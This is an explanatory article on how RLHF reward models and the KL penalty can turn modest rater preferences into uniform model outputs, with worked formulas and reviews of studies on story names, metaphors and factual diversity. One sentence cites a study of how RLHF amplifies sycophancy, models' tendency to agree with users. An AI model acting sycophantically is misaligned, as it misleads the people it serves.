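# How pooled human preferences can make the outputs of RLHF-trained models uniform despite anti-bias training

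## What is RLHF, and what does it mean for its outputs to be uniform?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. It helped turn systems that continued text into assistants such as ChatGPT, and developers still use it alongside newer methods. When a request has many good answers, assistants trained this way often give nearly the same one every time.

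Uniformity is easy to see in short stories. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four models from different developers for a story, with no further instructions. They sent each model five wordings of the request, such as "Tell me a story", 1,000 times each. Of the 20,000 stories, 51.2% contained a lighthouse, 26.5% had a character called Elias, 16.7% a Mara and 13.1% an Elara. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found the same names across 20 models and four languages. When they took no steps against repetition, two characters drawn at random from the same batch of stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average.

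None of this yet shows that RLHF is the cause. Hamilton and Mimno did not determine what was, and models go through several stages of training, any of which could have contributed.

### How preference training works

Developers begin with a base model, a network trained on trillions of words of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In *Lecture 1* of a course on RLHF, the researcher Nathan Lambert compares how two models continue the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, which was trained as an assistant, wrote two complete sentences about Bush's time in office and stopped.

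*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the classic recipe for getting from one to the other, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and had them write good answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3, its base model, to imitate those answers. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, used about 13,000 prompts.

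Next, the contractors worked as raters, each ranking four to nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one the rater preferred. Raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so disagreement was common even within a small group that OpenAI had screened. As Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, the label means only that the chosen answer was better than the alternative, and both may be good or both wrong. Many products also ask users to pick between two answers or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, though companies may use those clicks only for evaluation. Much of the feedback in current training comes from other AI models.

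Developers cannot ask a person about every answer a model might produce, so they train a second model, the reward model, to predict what raters would choose. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The usual link between these numbers and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of answers A and B, P is the probability that a rater picks A, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which converts any number into a probability. If story A scores 1.4 and story B scores 1.0, the gap is 0.4 and the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 60%. A gap of 2 would make it 88%, and no gap would make it 50%. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the prediction, because it depends only on the gap.

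Training works in the opposite direction, starting from the raters' labels and adjusting the scores until the predicted probabilities fit those labels as well as possible. If 60 raters in 100 choose story A, the gap between the scores settles near 0.4, whether 60 people love A and 40 love B or all 100 are close to indifferent and lean slightly towards A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of these methods, cites a formal result that when raters differ, pairwise choices alone are not enough to identify the mix of tastes behind them.

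Reinforcement learning is the last step. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The goal of the adjustment is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In this expression, x is a prompt, y is an answer the model generates for it, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer to that prompt. E means the average over many prompts and answers. The model in training is π, treated as a set of probabilities over possible answers. The reference model, π_ref, is the model before this step, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities in π have moved from those in π_ref. It is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π, where π(y|x) is the probability of answer y given prompt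 x. It is zero when the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized.

If the reference model produces each of the two stories half the time, moving to 90% story A would raise the average score by 0.16 and the KL divergence from 0 to about 0.37. At β = 1 the penalty is about 0.37, more than the gain, so the score minus the penalty would fall. At β = 0.1 the penalty is under 0.04, well below the gain, so it would rise.

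Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty is meant to keep the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and to prevent mode collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few answers although many others would be acceptable. How well it prevents mode collapse depends on β. Lambert explains in *Lecture 10* of the same course that training with a large β barely changes the reference model's probabilities, while training with a small one concentrates them on the highest-scoring answers. Some 2026 recipes, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3, drop the penalty altogether. Lambert discusses these recipes in the context of multi-step work with software tools, where a program can often check the result, so they are weak evidence about how developers train a model to write stories.

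Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO). Rafailov and colleagues, who introduced DPO, showed that at the best solution of the objective above, an answer's reward depends on how much more probable the answer is under the trained model than under the reference model. Putting that relation into the Bradley-Terry formula gives a rule for training directly on preference pairs. In theory, this rule has the same optimum as the original objective.

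### Three kinds of uniformity

Uniform outputs are answers that are the same or nearly the same. This is close to the opposite of a uniform distribution in statistics, where every outcome is equally likely. Sameness is a concern for requests like the one for a story, but not for questions with one right answer. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) therefore sorts tasks by which parts of an answer should vary, and includes tasks where researchers should expect identical answers.

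A single model can repeat itself across its outputs, which *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) calls intra-model repetition. In Hamilton and Mimno's stories, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used the name Elias more than 10,000 times per million words and almost never used Mara. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini used Mara about as often as Gemini used Elias. Someone who used only one of these models would keep seeing the same name.

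Different models can also resemble each other, which Jiang and colleagues call inter-model homogeneity. If our reader switched from Gemini to GPT, they would get a new name but quite possibly the same lighthouse, since all four models used the word hundreds of times as often as published novels do. This matters to anyone who consults several assistants for variety. The resemblance is also easy to overstate, because two answers to the same prompt will share a subject and some vocabulary whoever writes them. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that this expected overlap accounts for much, though not all, of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues reported.

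The remaining kind of uniformity is narrow coverage, where the answers span less than the range people want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. A model could produce fifty differently worded replies that were all secular, and a test that compared only the wording would find plenty of variety. To measure this gap, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose among answers written to express contrasting values. They then scored the free responses of 21 models to the same prompts. Almost all the models' English responses fell on the side of secular values and individual self-expression, compared with only 41% of the people's preference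 scores.

That figure depends on two broad dimensions of value and on an AI judge, which agreed with the labels on the survey's hand-curated answers 80 to 91% of the time. It doesn't measure the share of users whom assistants satisfy, but it does show that people differed a good deal more than the models did.

### Uniformity is not the same as slant

A slant is a consistent lean in one direction, such as favouring one group or opinion. Uniformity and slant often occur together, so they are easy to confuse.

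If a model writes 100 stories about a doctor and the doctor is a man in all of them, the stories are uniform in the doctor's gender and slanted towards men. If a developer retrains the model and the doctor is now a woman in all 100, the old stereotype is gone but the stories are just as uniform. They are now slanted towards women, which a test that looked only for the stereotype of the male doctor would not detect. A mixture of 50 women and 50 men would remove both the slant and the uniformity in gender.

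Bias and uniformity can occur separately. With 70 stories about men and 30 about women, the set leans towards men without being uniform. A balanced set might consist of 50 stories about a Dr Elara and 50 about a Dr Elias, all set in the same fishing village. It would pass a test of gender balance, but most readers would still call the stories the same.

### What anti-bias training is

Anti-bias training uses examples, rules or reward signals intended to stop a model from stereotyping or favouring named groups or views. Ordinary RLHF does not reliably prevent such bias. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT generated about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but did not improve significantly on Winogender or CrowS-Pairs, two tests for social stereotypes.

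Developers can try to reduce bias at almost any point in the pipeline. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of training texts with gendered pronouns or similar words swapped so that "he" and "she" occur equally often in the same roles. *BiasFreeBench* (2025) compares several methods that act later. These include supervised fine-tuning on unbiased answers, DPO on pairs in which the biased answer is always the rejected one, and Safe RLHF, which adds a second scoring model for harm next to the one for helpfulness. Another method identifies the change in a model's internal weights that corresponds to bias and subtracts it, without further preference training. *BiasGRPO* (2026) reduces bias during reinforcement learning itself, with an algorithm that compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same prompt.

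Companies publish less about their own practice, but Anthropic has described part of what it does. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of written traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. Anthropic also adds rules on political neutrality to the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation in its app. It tests for slant with pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political perspectives, and checks whether both get equally thorough answers. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores of 95% and 96% on this test for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test measures balance between two sides, not how much the model's answers vary when many people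 send the same prompt.

All these methods require someone to identify the bias first. A developer can write a pair of answers that differ in the doctor's gender, or a rule about political parties, but no developer had a reason to write a rule about how often a model mentions lighthouses.

### From raters to outputs

The suspected route from human preferences to uniform outputs starts with the people who judge the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned GPT-3 to "a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and their own researchers. Those people may favour things that no instruction mentions, such as familiar and predictable text. Training condenses their choices into a score and pushes the model towards whatever scores highest. If the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak, this can turn a modest majority preference into almost the only answer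 the model gives. Every user receives outputs shaped by these preferences, including those who would have chosen differently.

Any link in this chain could be weak even if the others hold. An unrepresentative group of raters might have much the same taste in stories as everyone else. A strong penalty might preserve most of the variety in the reference model. Or the reference model might already have been uniform before raters compared any answers, in which case preference training did not cause the uniformity. Checking the whole chain in one model would require the raters' choices, their instructions and the model's state at each stage. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open model whose developers have released their full human preference data along with the methods they used to collect it.

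## How uniform are model outputs, and compared with what?

Outputs are the easiest part of this process to study, because anyone with access to a model can send it the same prompt fifty times and compare the answers. Deciding how similar the answers must be to count as uniform is harder. Fifty human writers asked for a metaphor about time would repeat some images, and several would probably choose a river.

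### The Artificial Hivemind study

Jiang and colleagues wanted to measure repetition on real requests as well as on artificial tasks such as picking a random number. They used GPT-4o to select short English requests with many possible good answers from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They named the resulting set of 26,070 requests Infinity-Chat. People had asked, for example, for a joke about electric vehicles or advice on buying a used laptop. To check the selection, 86 people judged a sample of 100 requests, with three people judging each one. For 89 of the requests, a majority agreed that several answers would be equally valid.

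For the main experiment, the researchers chose 100 of these requests and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, though their main results cover 25 models. The sampling settings allowed the answers to vary. At a temperature of 1.0, the software picks each next word at random according to the model's own probabilities, and the top-p setting of 0.9 removed only the least likely words, which together account for about a tenth of the probability.

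Nobody could read and compare that many answers by hand, so Jiang and colleagues used an embedding model from OpenAI. An embedding model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar content get similar lists. The usual way to compare two lists is their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the lists for two answers, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, √(a · a). Identical answers score 1, and answers with nothing in common score close to 0. Jiang and colleagues reported the share of pairs scoring above 0.7 and above 0.8, and treated high shares as evidence of mode collapse.

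They found a great deal of repetition within single models. The average similarity among one model's 50 answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. With min-p, a sampling method that its inventors had promoted as a way to get more varied text, 81% of pairs still scored above 0.7 and 61.2% above 0.8. Paraphrasing the request also made little difference. In a test with 30 requests and 42 models, answers to the original wording had an average similarity of 0.821 to each other and 0.781 to answers to the paraphrases.

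To look for repetition across models, the researchers pooled all 1,250 answers to each request (50 from each of 25 models) and picked out the 50 most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, they would all have come from one.

The study's main example was a request for a metaphor involving time. When Jiang and colleagues plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions, they saw two clusters, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

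### One dominant image and many rare ones

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this example using two sets of answers. They collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 more recent models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Jiang and colleagues shared 2,150 of their original answers from 43 models with publicly available weights. Another model, Claude Fable 5, then identified what each answer compared time to.

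A river appeared in 90.2% of the original answers and 80.5% of the new ones, so the answers were concentrated, but weavers did not form a second cluster in either set. Weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the original answers, behind thieves at 4.5%. In the new answers, sculptors (18.4%), pickpockets (16.4%) and weavers (13.6%) were all fairly common, followed by a long tail of images such as trains, glaciers and candles.

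Those shares add up to more than 100% because 132 of the new answers offered several metaphors. Most of these answers came from five of the 15 models. Of the 617 answers with a single metaphor, 85.1% used the river, so two of them drawn at random would both be about rivers roughly 72% of the time.

The two clusters seem to have come from plotting the answers in two dimensions. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and in the new data the best two-dimensional view captured only 25 to 41% of the variation. When Schaeffer and colleagues ran three clustering methods on the original answers without first reducing them to two dimensions, the methods found 4, 5 and more than 40 clusters. These counts vary too much to be a good guide to how many ideas the answers contain. In an October 2026 revision of their paper, Jiang and colleagues call the weaver cluster secondary.

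Time was also a favourable example. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors about 11 other topics, including love, food and the Internet, and each model's answers were most similar for time. Across all 12, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify. That is still high for a request with no right answer, but well short of 80 or 90%.

The rarer images already turn up under the plain prompt, so a different prompt might make them more common. If models produced only rivers and weavers, developers would have to retrain them to get anything else. Jiang and colleagues concluded from the failure of min-p that the solution must come from training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one sampling method's failure is little evidence about the alternatives, especially since they reanalyzed the human ratings that min-p's inventors collected and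 found no gain in diversity.

They tested this with five new wordings. One told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another told it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else. Both reduced the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35%. The poet wording also more than tripled one measure of the pooled answers' spread in embedding space.

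The gain in ideas is less clear. A count of ideas that gives less weight to rare ones rose from 3.3 to about 4.0, an increase small enough to be chance. The share of answers that the labelling model could not classify roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39 and 45%. The researchers did not test the quality of the new metaphors. So prompting can make a model's most common answer less frequent, but it may not add many new ideas, and it works only if the user or the company adds the instruction.

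### Why a similarity score needs a comparison group

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without knowing what similarity to expect. Jiang and colleagues compared their scores with those of answers to different prompts, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. One such pair might be a blurb for an invented religion and a paragraph on what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. These lack the shared subject and vocabulary that any two answers to the same prompt would have.

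Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked for pairs of answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor about a river and one about a thief. They identified these pairs in two ways, once by having a language model label the main idea of each answer and once by clustering the embeddings. The median similarity was 0.70 with the labels and 0.72 with the clusters, so more than half of the pairs with different ideas already passed the lower threshold of 0.7. Many passed the higher one too:

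| Pairs of answers | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (by label) | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (by cluster) | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs (with min-p) | 61.2% |

The uniformity of model outputs looks very large when they are compared with answers to different prompts, but it shrinks to a factor of between two and three when they are compared with answers to the same prompt that express different ideas.

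Even this remaining gap is hard to interpret. The bottom row of the table includes pairs that express the same idea, while the two rows above exclude them. Any group of writers, human or not, would show such a gap if they sometimes had the same idea. The gap confirms that ideas recur, but not that they recur more often than they would among human writers.

The comparison could instead understate the effect, because all the pairs with different ideas came from models. If models share a writing style, that style could make different ideas look more alike than they would in human writing, and the comparison group would be too similar. Schaeffer and colleagues found that style adds almost nothing to similarity when the prompts differ, but they could not rule out that it matters when the prompt is the same.

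The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers has the same problem. Jiang and colleagues gave only the low end of the scale, which is one model if every model answers in its own way. At the high end, where it makes no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is closer to the count for distinct models than to the count for interchangeable ones, but nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers who each answered 50 times.

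### Factual claims compared with a web search

Metaphors are a small part of what people ask models for. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured variety in factual claims instead, and compared the models' outputs with the top 40 pages of a Google search on the same topic.

They tested 27 systems from OpenAI and from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, released between late 2022 and 2025. The 155 topics ranged from nuclear weapons and free speech to the Berlin Wall and K-pop, and the researchers asked about each in 200 ways. A language model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million separate claims, and a second model grouped claims that meant the same thing. For each system and topic, the researchers then calculated

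D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims that have meaning i. D is the effective number of different claims. If a system makes two claims equally often, D is 2. If it makes one of them 90% of the time, D falls to about 1.4, because the rare claim adds little variety. Ecologists use the same formula to measure the diversity of species.

Variety increased with newer releases in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in GPT-5 and Gemma 3. This contradicts the common view that model diversity is stuck at a low level or getting worse. But every system still produced fewer different claims than the web pages contained. GPT-5 came closest, averaging 2,621 effective claims against 3,110 for the search, which makes the search 18.7% more diverse. According to the University of Copenhagen's press release about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026),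 GPT-5 gives "at least 18.7 per cent less varied information" than Google, but on these figures it is about 16% less.

The true gap is probably larger, because forty pages were too few to reveal all the claims a longer search would find. Wright and colleagues therefore treat their figure for the web as a minimum. GPT-5 also scored far higher than most other systems. Models that answered from memory had an estimated average of about 940 effective claims. Giving them passages from web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, raised this to about 1,600. Small models produced more varied claims than large ones, perhaps because large models memorise more of their training text and return to the same parts of it.

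The study also found narrow coverage. For eight countries, the researchers checked whether the models' claims about local people and events matched Wikipedia in English or in the local language. The claims were significantly closer to the English version for five countries and to the local version for none. All the questions were in English, so someone who asked in Japanese or Russian might get a different mix.

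We should expect some gap in this comparison, because forty web pages have many authors while all the answers from one system come from a single model. A person who reads one web page may learn no more than a person who reads one answer. The difference appears across a population, when thousands of people who would once have read different pages ask the same model. D also doesn't measure accuracy, so a web page full of mistakes would add to the count.

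### When people disagree but the score does not

The evidence so far concerns outputs, but Jiang and colleagues also studied the reward models used in training. Most preference datasets contain too few judgements of each answer to show whether people agree, so the researchers had 25 people rate each of 750 answers from 1 to 5 and collected 25 judgements on each of 500 pairs of answers. People often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly across the options.

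The researchers then compared the average human ratings with the scores of six leading reward models. The models' scores followed the human averages much less closely for answers that people had rated about equally good, and for answers that people disagreed about, than they did overall. Jiang and colleagues argue that a reward model may give clearly different scores to two answers that people like equally, and that training would then favour one for no good reason.

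The argument is plausible, but a drop in correlation is weak evidence for it. When people rate a set of answers almost equally, chance accounts for more of the variation in their ratings, so even a very good reward model would correlate less with the ratings. Jiang and colleagues also did not train a model on these scores to see whether its answers became more uniform.

Image generation provides a more direct test of how reward models handle unusual tastes. Developers often train image models much as they train chatbots, using a reward model that has learned which pictures people like. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked what these reward models do when a user wants a picture that most people don't like.

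In one experiment, an AI model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to request features that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting or a gloomy mood. One rewritten prompt asked for a lonely scene of a dim street with a barely visible red bus. Image models then produced one picture from each original caption and another from the rewritten version, and each reward model had to pick the picture that better matched the rewritten prompt. For the bus prompt, the reward model HPSv3 gave 11.9 points to the dark picture that the prompt described and 14.6 to the conventional one.

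Overall, HPSv3 picked the right picture 38% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Other reward models scored between 57% and 85%. Two older models that match pictures to text, and were not trained on preferences, scored 91% and 97%, so the prompts were not too hard to understand. Guo and colleagues took the correct answers from a large AI model whose choices agreed closely with those of human judges.

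The preference can carry over into the pictures. DanceFlux is a version of the image model Flux Dev, trained further on an earlier HPS reward model and a score for matching the prompt. In about 64% of cases, the picture it made from the rewritten prompt matched that prompt no better than the picture it made from the original caption. But Google's Nano Banana and Flux Krea followed the unusual requests far better. Flux Krea's developers had trained it towards their own taste instead of a general average.

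These reward models arguably worked as intended, since their makers built them to find pictures that most people like, and a blurry photograph is usually a mistake. Guo and colleagues answer that the user had explicitly asked for these features, and that only blur could count as a technical flaw. Either way, the experiment measured a slant towards conventional beauty, not uniformity. Each model made one picture per prompt, so the results cannot show whether it would have made the same picture again.

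### How large is the effect?

Simple counts of what the answers contain are the most reliable figures because they do not depend on a similarity threshold. About nine in ten of the original time metaphors mention a river, and across a dozen topics the most common idea makes up about half of the answers. These counts show that models repeat themselves a great deal, but not whether they do so more than people would.

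Jiang and colleagues collected thousands of human ratings but no human answers. This is a serious gap for their main example, because people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a model that does the same might just be reflecting what people write. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to fill the gap with a small pilot, paying people online to answer three prompts, but dropped the results because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

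Some studies do compare models with people. Hamilton and Mimno compared model stories with published novels, and ordinary human habit doesn't easily explain the models' excess of characters called Elias. But novelists choose names over months and try to avoid each other's, while the models were responding to "Tell me a story". Zhang and colleagues' five-country survey recorded which prepared answers people preferred, not what they would have written themselves.

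The trend over time is also uncertain. Wright and colleagues found that factual claims became more varied between 2022 and 2025. Yet when Schaeffer and colleagues measured newer models' metaphors using Jiang and colleagues' method, the average similarity within a model was 0.805, about the same as in the original study. Schaeffer's and Jiang's groups used different models and prompts, so the comparison could have missed a modest change. Models may also now state a wider range of facts while still using the same metaphors.

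## How can a modest majority preference become almost the only answer?

Suppose 60 out of 100 raters prefer story A to story B. With common settings, the model that best satisfies the standard RLHF training objective tells story A about 98% of the time, rather than the 60% that would match the raters. This follows from the formulas in the first section, and it happens even without errors in the ratings, the reward model or the training algorithm.

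### From 60% of raters to 98% of answers

The reward model converts the raters' split into a gap between two scores. If a share p of raters prefers A, the Bradley-Terry model fits their choices when

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p/(1 − p) is the odds that a rater picks A. For a 60/40 split the odds are 1.5, which gives the gap of about 0.4 from the first section.

Reinforcement learning then trades this gap against the KL penalty. Let s be the probability that the reference model tells story A, let q be the probability after training, and suppose that A and B are the only stories. The quantity to maximise is

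q · r(A) + (1 − q) · r(B) − β [q log(q/s) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − s))]

It reaches its maximum where its slope with respect to q is zero, which happens when

log(q / (1 − q)) = log(s / (1 − s)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

Replacing the reward gap with log(p/(1 − p)) and removing the logarithms gives

q / (1 − q) = s / (1 − s) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Training multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved an equivalent formula, which also holds for DPO. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so an 80/20 split among raters, which is odds of 4 to 1, multiplies the reference model's odds by 4^10, or about a million. The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A if the reference model gave A and B equally often.

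| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | over 99.99% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

At β = 1 the exponent is 1, so the model reproduces the raters' split. Slocum and colleagues treat values of β between 0.01 and 0.1 as typical because published recipes, including those for InstructGPT and DPO, use values in that range.

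They extend the argument to wording, arguing that even if raters hardly care which of two synonyms appears in a sentence, training will still settle on one of them nearly all the time. That seems too strong for β = 0.1, where a 51/49 split only becomes 60/40. The claim does hold at β = 0.01, and it can hold at β = 0.1 if the reward model is slightly wrong, since a mistaken reward gap of 0.4 between two equally good words has the same effect as a real 60/40 preference. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey, also warns that pooling errors that look minor in the reward model can become much larger when a developer optimises against it.

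Most open-ended requests have far more than two possible answers, so a modest preference for one answer may not make it dominant. Suppose a reference model tells 1,000 stories equally often, and raters choose one of them over each of the others by 60 to 40. At β = 0.1, that story's share rises from 0.1% to only about 5%, because the other 999 together still make up most of the output. Suppose instead that half of the stories contain a lighthouse, and that raters choose those over the rest by 60 to 40 and have no other preferences. The share with a lighthouse rises from 50% to 98%, while the stories still differ in every other way. On this account, we should expect repeated features well before repeated texts, much as the models in the previous section wrote about the same river in many different ways.

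A feature that most raters like can also become rare if a few answers without it score even higher. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which studies models' tendency to agree with their users, gives a construction that works for any trait. Suppose every lighthouse story scores 1, while 99% of the other stories score 0 and 1% score 2. If the model starts out producing both kinds equally often, lighthouses appear in 72% of the stories at β = 1. At β = 0.1 they appear in fewer than 1%, because the outputs are now concentrated almost entirely on the small group that scores 2.

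### Is the KL penalty to blame?

Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the KL penalty, although developers add the penalty partly to prevent mode collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the pressure to collapse to the other half of the objective, maximising the average reward, and holds that the penalty only counteracts this pressure.

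The case without a penalty supports this second view. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers a question on which raters split 51 to 49. With no penalty, the best policy is to give the majority's answer every time, however small its lead. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports the same tendency in planning tasks, where variety kept falling during training without a penalty. Adding a penalty preserved some variety but lowered accuracy on the training problems.

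The disagreement is mostly about what counts as a cause. The KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the model's answers, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more of them. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is higher when the reference model assigns those answers low probability. Subtracting β times the KL divergence therefore rewards variety and penalizes answers that are improbable under the reference model, both with the same strength. A developer who lowers β to let the model move away from the reference model's undesirable behavior also lowers the reward for variety. Slocum and colleagues criticize this coupling, and their method, Soft Preference Learning, sets the two strengths separately.

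### When the reference model's lean survives

Setting β to 1 preserves an 80/20 split only if the reference model gives both answers equally often. Otherwise, Xiao and colleagues point out, the reference model's bias toward one answer carries over into the trained model, even when the reward model represents the raters perfectly.

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 99% of the time and raters prefer B by 60 to 40. Multiplying the reference odds of 99 to 1 in favour of A by the raters' odds of 40 to 60 gives 66 to 1. After training, B still appears only about 1.5% of the time, even though most raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case, in which the model virtually disregards a minority's preference, preference collapse.

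A smaller β makes B more common here. B would appear 37% of the time at β = 0.1 and 97% of the time at β = 0.05. At about β = 0.08, the model would match the raters' 60/40 split. A prompt with a different split, or a different lean in the reference model, would need a different β, but developers usually choose one β for a whole training run. The trained model can therefore keep the reference model's lean on some prompts and exaggerate the raters' preferences on others.

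Xiao and colleagues tested this on two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using a public collection of 112,000 preference pairs for training and another 12,500 for testing. For each prompt, they generated two answers and calculated their relative probability under the model. The reference model often put nearly all the probability on one of the two, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They then measured how far each trained model's relative probabilities were from those the reward model implied, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Standard RLHF scored 2.23 for Llama and 1.16 for OPT. Their own method, which replaces the KL penalty with a reward for entropy on all but improbable answers, scored 1.57 and 0.68, improvements of 29% and 41%. The Llama result is for β = 1; at β = 0.1, the best improvement for that model was about 13%.

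The lopsided probabilities may reflect length more than opinion. A model's probability for a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that this contributes to the pattern. Standard RLHF also did not make these models uniform. At β = 1, the standard Llama model had hardly moved from its reference model, and its outputs had an entropy of 1.05, compared with 0.79 for the version that best matched the reward model. The experiment is still reasonable evidence that a reference model's lean can survive training.

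Doing without the reference model is also difficult. Xiao and colleagues first tried to match the reward model's preferences across all possible texts, but their language models sometimes stopped producing natural language. One output repeated the word "thank". Most strings of words are nonsense, and a reward model trained on real answers may not score them reliably.

### A score for one answer at a time

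A rater who compares two stories can say which is better. The same person might also want ten different stories from ten requests, but preference pairs don't record that wish, and a reward model that scores each story separately could not represent it.

Always telling the highest-scoring story maximizes the average reward. If story A scores 1.4 and story B scores 1.0, telling A every time gives an average reward of 1.4, while an even mixture gives 1.2. The same is true with more stories, because an average can't exceed the highest score in it. Someone who had already read A nine times would probably prefer B, but the score doesn't account for repetition, so A still scores 1.4 the tenth time.

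The only part of the objective that favours a spread of answers is the entropy inside the KL penalty. The developer sets its strength through β, rather than deriving it from the raters' judgments. The same problem would occur even if the raters were perfectly representative and their tastes perfectly consistent.

### What pooling hides

Pooling also removes information about who preferred what. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but does not reach the reward model, such as the rater's income or how they interpret the instructions. The paper examines what a reward model learns from data with hidden context if it has unlimited comparisons and sees every pair of answers equally often.

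A reward model trained on pooled preferences provably ranks answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. An answer can therefore get the top score by doing fairly well against every alternative, even if one of them would beat it in a direct vote.

Suppose raters compare a sharp political joke, a pun and a long anecdote. 60% of them rank the political joke first, the pun second and the anecdote last. The other 40% rank the pun first, the anecdote second and the political joke last. The political joke beats each alternative by 60 to 40, so it wins 60% of its comparisons. The pun wins 40% of its comparisons with the political joke and all of its comparisons with the anecdote, so it wins 70% overall and gets the highest reward.

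Fitting Bradley-Terry scores to these votes puts the pun about 0.3 above the political joke. At β = 0.1, a model that began by telling all three equally often would end up telling the pun about 95% of the time. The political joke, which 60% of raters like best, would nearly disappear. If the developer had left the anecdote out of the comparisons, the political joke would have scored higher than the pun. So the dominant answer may not be the majority's favourite, and it can depend on which alternatives raters saw.

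Pooling also hides how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth −1 to 80% of customers and 10 to the other 20%. Including it has an average value of 1.2, but customers prefer answers without it by 80 to 20. If the chatbot was equally likely to mention or omit the grants before RLHF, then with β = 0.1 it would mention them in about one in a million answers afterwards.

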